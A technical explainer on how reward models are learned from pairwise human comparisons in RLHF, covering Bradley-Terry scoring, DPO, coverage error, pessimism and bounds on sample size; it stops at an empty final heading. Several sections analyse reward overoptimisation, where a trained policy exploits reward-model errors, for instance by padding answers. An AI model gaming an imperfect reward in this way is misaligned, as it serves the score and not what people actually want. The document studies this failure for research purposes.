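# Data coverage versus expressive power in learning human preferences from comparisons

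## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such judgements to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. Another reason, which Lambert gives in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

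A reward model can fail for lack of coverage, when the responses people compared are not representative of those it later has to score. It can also fail for lack of expressive power, when no reward function it can represent matches people's actual preferences. Spending on more judgements, or better chosen ones, improves coverage, while spending on a larger model usually increases expressive power.

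### One judgement, one score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the task was to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old is nervous about a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever and that he is nervous. If a labeller reads the post and marks the longer summary as better, the result is one comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a winner.

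A comparison carries little information because it doesn't record why the winner is better or by how much. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong. Some labelling interfaces record the strength of a preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce it to a win or a loss before training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to get more comparisons from each prompt. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, and nine yield thirty-six.

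The usual bridge from wins and losses to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The function on the right is the logistic function, often written σ. If both responses have the same reward, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is 1.5 higher, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the chance is 1/1.22, or about 82%. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Under this model, people therefore disagree, and at a gap of 1.5 roughly one judgement in five favours the response with the lower reward.

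The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward. Scores of 2 and 0.5 predict the same judgements as scores of 102 and 100.5. The constant added to both scores can even vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A raw score of 3 means nothing by itself, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores after training so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.

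Giving each response a single score assumes that preferences are not circular, so it cannot represent people who choose A over B, B over C and C over A. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows in a toy example that a model without this restriction can need more judgements, because it estimates each pair separately.

To train the reward model, developers start from a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. The loss for one comparison is

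loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is now the model's own score. If the model already scores the winner 1.5 higher, the loss is 0.20. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.70, and the correction to the scores is about four and a half times as strong. Training averages this loss over all comparisons and adjusts the parameters to lower it. In the simplest version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out, the pretrained network turns each prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning a reward is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists.

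The trained reward model can score any text, including responses unlike any that labellers saw. The loss has no terms for those responses, so their scores come from the model's inductive bias, which is how its architecture, features and pretraining lead it to generalise to unjudged text.

### Three ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training, called the policy, writes a response, receives the reward model's score, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would chase any quirk in the scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The quantity they maximise is

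average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses. A response that has become a hundred times likelier contributes log 100, or 4.6, which lowers the reward by 0.46 when β is 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. One is to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer. The other, which concerns coverage, is to keep the policy near the kinds of responses the reward model saw in training.

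This trade-off has an exact solution, which Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a reward gap of 1.5 multiplies the relative odds of two responses by 4.5; with β at 0.5 the factor is 20, and with β at 0.1 it is about 3.3 million. The last factor is less extreme than it seems, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Spread over a hundred tokens, it amounts to a shift of about 16% per token. Errors in the reward also affect the policy exponentially.

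Best-of-N needs no further training. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for sixteen responses and 5.9 for a thousand. Because this grows only logarithmically with N, best-of-N stays fairly close to the original policy. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a large N makes it easier to find rare responses that the reward model overrates.

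Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the exact solution backwards. If the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), then the reward must equal β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when one response is compared with another, so the ratios can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

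loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest changes on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. The policy now acts as its own reward model and has the same weakness, because the loss includes only responses that somebody compared. Since probabilities must sum to one, training also changes the probabilities of all other responses, but no comparison determines whether they rise or fall.

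### Three sources of error

Stiennon and colleagues attribute their reward model's imperfections to its limited capacity, the small amount of comparison data it saw, and the narrow distribution of summaries in that data. A larger model helps with these problems to very different degrees.

A reward model has representation error when no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences. For example, a model that could measure only length would misjudge a concise and complete summary, however many comparisons it was trained on. Adding parameters can reduce this error, in principle to zero, if a single score per response can describe the preferences.

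Estimation error arises where comparisons exist but are too few or too noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other at the same rate on the Reddit summaries. This noise averages out slowly. For a pair with a true gap of 1.5, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.5 after 25 independent judgements, 0.26 after 100 and 0.13 after 400, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Adding parameters doesn't reduce the noise, and it gives the model more capacity to memorise it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model with every pair from a ranking as a separate example, the same response appeared in as many as eight pairs, and the model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs for a prompt together fixed this. A larger pretrained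 model may still need fewer labels in practice if its features already separate good responses from bad ones, but that gain comes from what it learned in pretraining.

Coverage error arises where there are no comparisons. Two reward functions can agree on every response people judged and disagree on all the others. Both then have the same loss, so fitting cannot determine which is right. Adding parameters does not help in principle, because a more flexible model can represent more of these equally good candidates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) bounds how much a policy can gain from a given set of comparisons when possible responses far outnumber the comparisons. The bound holds however one fits the reward model, because the proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly. It assumes a "reward-blind" starting policy, one that contains no information about which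 responses are good. Real language models contain a good deal of this information, and extra parameters could make up for missing judgements only through it.

Coverage also matters when model size is fixed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained the same small scoring layer on top of the same frozen 8-billion-parameter language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and evaluated all four versions on one test set. How well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons helped explain accuracy, even after accounting for the size of the learned reward gaps. However, a reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

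### Why coverage error grows with use

The compared responses usually come from the reference policy or something close to it. Training then changes the policy, and the exponential formula shows how far the change can go. Suppose one odd type of response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing under the reference policy, and the reward model overrates it by 5 units while scoring all other responses equally. A team that judges 2,000 sampled responses will miss this type about four times in five, and the reward model will then be highly accurate on the responses they judged. But with β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of this type by exp(10), about 22,000, and produces it 69% of the time.

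A policy that maximises a score also drifts towards high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. In Zhao's example, labellers often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy learns to pad. Stiennon and colleagues found the beginnings of this in their own reward model. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Raising such a score until true quality levels off or falls is called overoptimisation, and later experiments measure it.

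A reward can remain reliable despite drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward over 25,600 answers per run from a policy that kept changing during training. The reward's predicted probabilities of correctness stayed within about 7 percentage points of the actual frequencies on average, compared with 14 for a competing method, and the average prediction never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But those answers could be checked against an answer key, which makes them easier to judge than taste or tact.

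The obvious remedy is to have people judge what the policy currently produces. Lambert describes a working assumption among developers that such on-policy data (loosely, data from the current family of models) are best. Offline data, gathered once beforehand, are cheaper and easier to reuse. Early practice was mixed. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the cycle of judging and training, but most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

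### A model in place of the person

Studying any of this with real labellers is expensive. To find where true quality begins to fall, an experimenter needs fresh judgements at many stages of training, for every size of reward model and every amount of data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the labellers with a "gold" reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained ordinary reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy against each by reinforcement learning or best-of-N. They could measure both the score being optimised and the gold score at every point. This design lets researchers change the number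 of parameters while holding the data fixed, or the reverse, which hardly anyone could afford to do with human labellers.

The main weakness of this set-up is that it uses a gold reward model in place of people. Gao and colleagues name as their chief limitation that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want, which arises, for instance, when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. The set-up also makes learning easier for the smaller reward models in other ways. The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models learning from it, which probably makes its preferences easier for them to represent than human ones. It was also trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so its scores for unusual responses, which the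 experiment treats as the truth, are extrapolations too.

Researchers still use gold reward models but have added checks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a gold reward model for most of its experiments, then substitutes pairwise judgements from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, as a more realistic alternative. These judgements don't depend on a single numerical score, but they still come from a model rather than from people.

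## Mathematical results on responses nobody has judged

The simplest reward model to analyse stores only one free number for each response. It can represent any assignment of scores to responses, so a failure must have a cause other than limited expressive power. It also has no inductive bias. Because it has no features or pretrained network, people's opinion of one response affects the score of another only through comparisons.

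### One free number per response

The comparison graph has a point for every response and a link between any two that people have compared. If labellers compared A with B and B with C, a path connects A to C, and the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, even though nobody compared A and C directly. If they compared only A with B and C with D, the graph has two unconnected parts. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D then doesn't change the predicted judgement for any compared pair, so the loss stays the same. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data on such a graph can rank an item in one part against an item in the other.

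A unique, finite best fit requires a connected graph, but connection alone does not guarantee one. If B won all ten of its comparisons with A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Ford proved the exact condition for a unique, finite best fit in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it in terms of graphs. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, there must be a path along the arrows from every response to every other. Capping the size of the scores also keeps the best fit finite, but it cannot determine how responses in unconnected parts of the graph rank against each other.

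For language models the graph is extremely sparse. Labellers compare two responses only if both answer the same prompt, so each prompt has its own graph. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token responses, and a prompt might get a few dozen comparisons at most. Nearly every response is an isolated point, and a free-number model would give it an arbitrary score.

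Reward models do better than this because they score responses through features that many responses share. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. The free-number model is the special case in which each response has its own feature. Under a linear reward, comparisons can determine the reward gap between any two responses, judged or not, if the difference between their features is a linear combination of the feature differences between responses that people have compared. If each response has its own feature, this requires a path between the two responses in the comparison graph, but the requirement is much weaker when responses share features.

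### A restriction that fills the gap

Suppose three responses have two features each: response 1 has (1, 0), response 2 has (1/2, 1/2) and response 3 has (0, 1). People have compared responses 1 and 2 but have never judged response 3. Response 2 won 82% of the comparisons, which under the Bradley-Terry model means its reward is about 1.5 higher than response 1's.

A linear reward with weights w₁ and w₂ gives response 1 a score of w₁, response 2 a score of (w₁ + w₂)/2 and response 3 a score of w₂. The gap between 2 and 1 is (w₂ − w₁)/2. If that gap is 1.5, then w₂ − w₁, the gap between 3 and 1, is 3. The model therefore predicts that 3 beats 1 about 95% of the time. It can make this prediction because response 3 lies on the straight line from 1 through 2, twice as far from 1 as 2 is.

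The free-number model fits the same judgements equally well with any reward for response 3:

| Rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 | Chance that 2 beats 1 | Chance that 3 beats 1 | Average loss on the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5, 3 (the linear fit) | 82% | 95% | 0.47 |
| 0, 1.5, 0 | 82% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 82% | 18% | 0.47 |

The data do not determine which of these rows training produces. The loss does not depend on response 3's number, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. If all three numbers start at zero, the scores end up at −0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the model gives response 3 a 68% chance of beating response 1, a figure that comes entirely from the starting value. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three lists of features to make a similar point, although the rewards it prints make the unseen response the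 worst of the three.

Now suppose the linear assumption is false. Let the second feature measure detail, so that response 1 is terse, response 2 is moderately detailed, and response 3 is long and padded. People like some detail but dislike padding, and the true rewards are 0, 1.5 and −1.5 (last row). The linear model still predicts that response 3 beats response 1 95% of the time, but the true probability is 18%.

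More judgements of the same pair make the wrong estimate look more certain. After 100 judgements, the standard error on the model's gap between responses 3 and 1 is about 0.5. After 10,000, it is about 0.05, around an estimated gap of 3 when the true gap is −1.5. The error carries over to a policy trained on these scores. If the reference policy produces each response a third of the time and β is 1, the best policy for the linear scores produces response 3 in 79% of cases. Its true average reward is −0.92, compared with 0 for the reference policy.

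Adding a third feature equal to the product of the first two gives the model one more parameter. This feature is 0 for responses 1 and 3 and 1/4 for response 2, and weights of 0, −1.5 and 9 reproduce the true rewards exactly. But the old linear solution, with weights of 0, 3 and 0, fits the judgements just as well, as do infinitely many others. The larger model no longer has representation error, but as with the free-number model, the judgements don't determine its score for response 3.

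So a correct restriction can make up for a missing judgement, but added freedom cannot. Judgements of responses 1 and 2 cannot show whether a restriction is correct, because a false one fits them just as perfectly. Asking people about response 3 would show which is correct. Only experiments can show how often the restrictions that real reward models get from pretraining are correct.

### DPO can be accurate on every judged response and still fail

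Song and colleagues prove that such a gap can affect a policy, using an example with three responses, A, B and C, and a reference policy that produces A and B but never C. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, is too low by the same small amount e on both A and B.

The learned policy then gives A and B each exp(−e/β) times their probability under the best policy. Those two probabilities sum to one under the best policy, so they sum to exp(−e/β) under the learned policy, and C gets the rest. With β at 0.1, C gets 39% of the probability if the error e is 0.05, and about 10% if it is 0.01.

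This policy predicts every judgement between A and B perfectly, because a shift common to both scores cancels in the comparison. A shift of any size would leave the DPO loss unchanged. Song and colleagues also require the scores themselves, as well as the gaps between them, to be nearly right, but the failure still occurs. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the shortfall on the quantity that DPO was meant to maximise.

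Real language models never give a string of tokens a probability of exactly zero. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the counterexample relies on events whose probability approaches zero. They construct a more realistic one in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's parameters are bounded, the best response is well represented in the data, and a poor response is present but rare. DPO then has at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, whatever the size of the dataset, as long as the poor response stays correspondingly rare.

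The 10% is the product of two probabilities. A response that makes up one part in N of the data has roughly a 1/e (37%) chance of appearing exactly once in N draws, and a response has a 1/(1 + e) (27%) chance of beating another whose reward is 1 higher. When both happen, the poor response wins its only comparison by chance, and DPO raises its probability. DPO can also make the policy worse than it was before training if a response that the reference policy rightly favours appears once and loses. In both cases, further judgements of the common responses don't correct the single mistaken judgement.

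### How far an error can grow

Developers can easily use held-back comparisons to estimate a reward model's error on the kinds of response people compared, but they need to know its error on the responses a trained policy will produce. A coverage coefficient measures how much larger the second error can be than the first.

Song and colleagues' global coefficient is the largest factor by which any policy could multiply the reference policy's probability of any response. If the reference policy produces some response once in 10,000 times, the coefficient is at least 10,000. For DPO they prove that

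shortfall ≤ constant × global coefficient × √ε

The shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best one on average reward minus the KL penalty, and ε is the mean squared error of the reward over the reference policy's responses. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the learned policy is the best one for the learned reward, its shortfall is at most the average error in a certain reward gap, namely the gap between a response drawn from the truly best policy and a response drawn from the learned one.
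2. An average error is never larger than the root of the average squared error.
3. Neither policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does, where C is the coefficient. Replacing both policies with the reference policy therefore changes the squared error on a pair by a factor of at most C², and its root by at most C.

The upper bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, an odd type of response appears once in 10,000 times and the reward model overrates it by 5 units, so the root mean squared error under the reference policy is only 0.05. Training makes that type about 6,900 times as likely. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 345, though the error on a response can never exceed 5. Still, the average error does rise, from 0.0005 under the reference policy to about 3.4 under the trained one.

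Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs less coverage if the scores are bounded, say between −R and R. The trained policy does at least as well on its own objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The trained policy's penalty, β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, therefore cannot exceed its gain in score. That gain is at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/β, and only policies within that distance of the reference policy need to be considered. The local coefficient is the largest factor by which any of these policies could multiply a response's probability. It is never larger than the global coefficient and can replace it in the bound. Developers can easily bound the scores by clipping or normalising them, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

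Local coverage can still be poor. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20, but under its exponential formula the best policy can multiply a single response's probability by up to exp(20), about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded. They also leave open whether reinforcement learning strictly needs local coverage.

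Their analysis suggests a way to improve DPO without collecting more judgements. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the existing comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on unjudged responses that the policy samples during training. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Song and colleagues take this to mean that their theory is incomplete, and suggest as one possible explanation that a separate reward model generalises better.

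### What extra parameters do to the bound

A larger reward model can reduce ε because it can fit preferences on the judged kinds of response more closely. It doesn't change the global or local coefficient, which depends only on the probabilities that policies assign to responses. If ε were zero, any finite coefficient would be harmless, but noisy judgements keep ε above zero. Halving the root error with a larger model offsets a doubling of the coefficient, but preference training can make rare responses thousands of times more likely.

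Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a finer coefficient, which does depend on the reward model. It considers every reward function the model could represent and, for each, divides two errors:

error in the average reward gap between the target policy and a baseline ÷ root mean squared error in the gaps between compared responses

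The target policy is the policy the learner is meant to match, and the coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes. A large value means that some function the model can represent could fit the comparisons well and still be badly wrong about the target policy.

In the three-response example, let the target policy always produce response 3 and the baseline always produce response 1. For the linear reward, any error in the gap between 3 and 1 is twice the error in the gap between 2 and 1, so the coefficient is 2. For the free-number model, the coefficient is infinite, because the model's reward for response 3 can be wrong by any amount even when the judged gap is exactly right. Adding the product feature to the linear model also makes the coefficient infinite, although it adds only one parameter.

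Zhan and colleagues show that the coefficient can reach its worst value, the square root of a ratio of probabilities, when the model can represent every function. Greater expressive power therefore makes it more plausible that the true reward is among the functions considered, as the theorem requires, but it can also increase the damage from poor coverage. The linear model's coefficient of 2 gives no guarantee if people actually dislike padding, because the theorem's requirement is then not met.

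Zhan and colleagues prove that a new response does not count as covered just because each of its tokens is familiar. A policy that makes each step at most twice as likely as it was in the data can make a sequence of 100 steps 2^100 times as likely, or about 10^30. They also construct cases in which coverage is good at every step but no method can get its shortfall below a fixed level, however many comparisons it is given. This holds even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for the separate steps, because people judge only whole sequences.

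Two simulations by Song and colleagues show the difference shared features make. In one, each of 100 responses had 16 features, and the true reward was linear in them. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features together spanned all 16 dimensions, and put the best response among the unjudged ones. As training went on, both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly moved probability to that best response, which had appeared in no comparison, while the average log probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

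The other simulation had 500 responses with no features, so learning about one gave no information about another. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the unjudged half, whose true rewards ranged from −10 to 10, although it had no information about which of those responses were good. The two simulations also differed in the number of responses and the spread of rewards, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of features. But changing those quantities could not have given the learner without features any information about the unjudged half.

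### Which sets of reward functions can be learned at all

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) show which sets of reward functions permit learning from a finite number of judgements, in a simplified setting where every response is either good or bad. They assume that the true reward function belongs to the set under consideration, called the reward class. The learner sees a number of prompts, each with several labelled responses from the reference policy. It must then select a good response from a fresh batch for a new prompt.

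The reference policy must produce good responses at least a fixed share of the time, or there would be nothing to select. If the share is 10%, a batch of 30 contains at least one good response about 96% of the time. A class is learnable if some method can, for any distribution of prompts, make the chance of a wrong selection arbitrarily small with a finite number of labelled prompts and a finite batch.

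Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. Consider d pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. There are 2^d ways to name a winner in each pair. Suppose that for every one of these ways, the class contains a function under which all the named winners are good and all the losers are bad. Knowing the winners of some pairs then gives no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists, and it is infinite if such sets can be arbitrarily large.

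An infinite dimension rules out learning because, however many labelled prompts there are, the class leaves the labels of enough pairs undetermined that a new batch will usually consist entirely of responses from pairs that never appeared in the training data. Any selection is then no better than a coin toss. When the dimension is finite, Hanneke and colleagues train a model to tell which of two responses is good when exactly one of them is, then use it to compare every pair of responses in the batch. If the batch contains B bad responses and the model is right about every pair with one good and one bad response, each good response wins at least B times and each bad one at most B − 1 times, so the response with the most wins must be good.

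The binary counterpart of the free-number model, with a free label for every response to each of infinitely many prompts, has an infinite alignment dimension, so no finite set of labels is enough for it. If a response instead counts as good when a weighted sum of its 4,096 features passes a threshold, the dimension is at most 4,096, because a linear rule on that many features cannot leave more pairs open. A neural network of fixed size with standard activation functions also has a finite dimension. Every reward model in use therefore has a finite dimension, though the number of labels that suffices in the proof grows with that dimension.

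A class of functions can be infinitely complex by the usual measure of flexibility in classification, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, and still have an alignment dimension of zero. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with two possible responses to each prompt. Every function in the class labels the first response good, while the second can be labeled good or bad independently on each of infinitely many prompts. The second response's label never affects which response to prefer, so a learner needs no labels. It selects the first response if the batch contains it and the second otherwise.

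The binary assumption suits tasks such as mathematics or programming, where an automatic check can pass or fail an answer, but it fits matters of taste less well. The labels also mark individual responses as good or bad instead of comparing them, and Hanneke and colleagues leave learning real-valued rewards from comparisons as an open problem. Their theorem assumes that new responses come from the same reference policy as the labelled ones, so it does not cover a policy that drifts towards unfamiliar responses.

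### Pessimism

When comparisons cannot determine how good a response is, a policy can still avoid it. Pessimistic methods rate each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the comparisons, then choose the policy with the highest rating.

Zhu and colleagues show the benefit in an example with four responses. The responses have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), omitting a third feature that is always zero, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. The true rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth response is best. All comparisons but one are between the first two responses. The other is between the second and third, and the second wrongly wins it about 27% of the time. When that happens, ordinary fitting gives the first feature a positive weight and selects one of the two worst responses. The expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however many times people compare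 the first two responses.

The pessimistic method subtracts a larger penalty where there are fewer comparisons. The weight on the first feature depends on a single judgement, so the first and second responses receive a large penalty. The fourth response counts as well covered and receives hardly any penalty, even though nobody has judged it, because it differs from the third in the same way as the first differs from the second, and people have compared the first and second many times. The shortfall now shrinks towards zero as people make more comparisons.

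Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions of any form. Their method keeps the reward function that best fits the comparisons and every other that fits almost as well, then evaluates each policy by whichever of these is least favourable to it. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the method measures each policy's reward relative to a baseline, usually the responses in the data. The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that the comparisons must cover one good policy rather than every policy the learner might consider. When the baseline is the responses in the data, the learned policy is also very likely to do at least as well as those responses.

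In the three-response example, pessimism with the free-number model always selects response 2, since the judgements are compatible with response 3 being terrible. This is the right choice if people dislike padding and response 3 is worth −1.5, but it gives up 1.5 units of reward if the linear assumption was right and response 3 is worth 3. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 cannot change the choice, so any such loss will continue.

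Pessimism with the linear model selects response 3 because it has the best worst case. After 100 judgements, a range of two standard errors puts response 3 between 2 and 4 units above response 1, and response 2 between 1 and 2 units above response 1. If people dislike padding, this choice is the same confident error as before. Pessimism protects only against reward functions that the model can represent, so it is safe only with a flexible model. But the more flexible the model is, the fewer unjudged responses the policy selects.

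For some classes, pessimism gives no basis for choosing a response. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, each prompt again has two possible responses. The first is always good, except at one unknown prompt, where the second is always good and the first may be bad. For a prompt outside the training data, only the first response is good under some plausible functions and only the second under others, so a pessimist rates both as bad. The class is still learnable, with an alignment dimension of 1.

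Zhan and colleagues note that the exact method is also hard to compute, because it has to find the least favourable reward function for every policy it considers. They suggest an approximation that turns the constraint on plausible rewards into a penalty. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as another rough substitute, but it is probably too weak to give the same guarantee. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is too weak, and Rashidinejad and Tian give a counterexample in which DPO goes wrong even though the best available policy has only a limited KL divergence from the reference policy.

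Rashidinejad and Tian offer a practical alternative that combines a pessimistic objective with a rule for discounting untrustworthy labels. The combined method scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers. It includes the discounting rule because pessimism alone does not protect good responses that the reference policy already gives but people have rarely judged. Pessimistic guarantees are relative to the best policy the data cover, and the reference policy may be better than that.

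A pessimistic policy also provides no evidence about whether avoiding a response was justified, because it stops producing that response. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same measure of uncertainty can instead guide data collection, by selecting the pair whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover least and asking people to compare them. Among the three responses, this rule selects responses 3 and 1 under the linear model, and response 3 with either of the others under the free-number model.

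## Mathematical results on how many comparisons are needed

A coverage coefficient limits how much an error can grow, but it doesn't give the number of judgements needed to make the error small in the first place. That number depends on how much can be learned about some responses from judgements of others, and on how developers choose the pairs.

### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives its limit from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt, and the policy must choose a relevant one. People compare M pairs, which someone fixes beforehand without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The policy can then move a KL divergence of at most K from a reward-blind reference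 policy, which earns μ on average. The result is

average gain over μ ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the limit that depends on M has a short proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt.
2. Because rewards are independent, the judgements carry no information about a response that appears in no comparison. Its expected reward stays at μ whatever method turns comparisons into scores, so choosing it gains nothing on average.
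3. The average gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the largest amount by which any judged and relevant response beats μ (or zero if none does).
4. For any positive number t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over the judged and relevant responses. Under a normal distribution each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so exp(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
5. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential. Taking logs, the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

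The part that depends on K uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution, plus the log of the average of the quantity's exponential under the second. Applied to t × (reward − μ), this bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, so under these assumptions a larger reward model cannot raise the data limit. More comparisons raise it slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, and raising it by one more would take about 86 million comparisons. If only 1% of responses are relevant, the same increase in comparisons raises the limit from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

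A policy can benefit from the extra data only if it can move further from the reference policy. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8.0, which caps the gain at 4.0 standard deviations however many comparisons there are. The paper therefore recommends increasing K in line with log(pM). With 500 times as many comparisons, K could rise by about 6.2.

A policy can come within a constant factor of the ceiling if people compare every pair in a small group of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, people can rank 774 responses completely. If all the responses are relevant, the best one is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With 600 comparisons, they can rank 34, and the best is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If judgements are noisy, each response's share of wins against the others averages out much of the noise, and the gain grows at the same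 rate but with a smaller constant.

Fixing the pairs in advance makes it harder to find the best responses. If judgements were noise-free and each pair could depend on earlier results, a knockout tournament with 300,000 comparisons would find the best of 300,001 responses, about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The theorem does not cover such adaptive collection, which the paper leaves to future work.

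### Slow growth in an experiment, for a different reason

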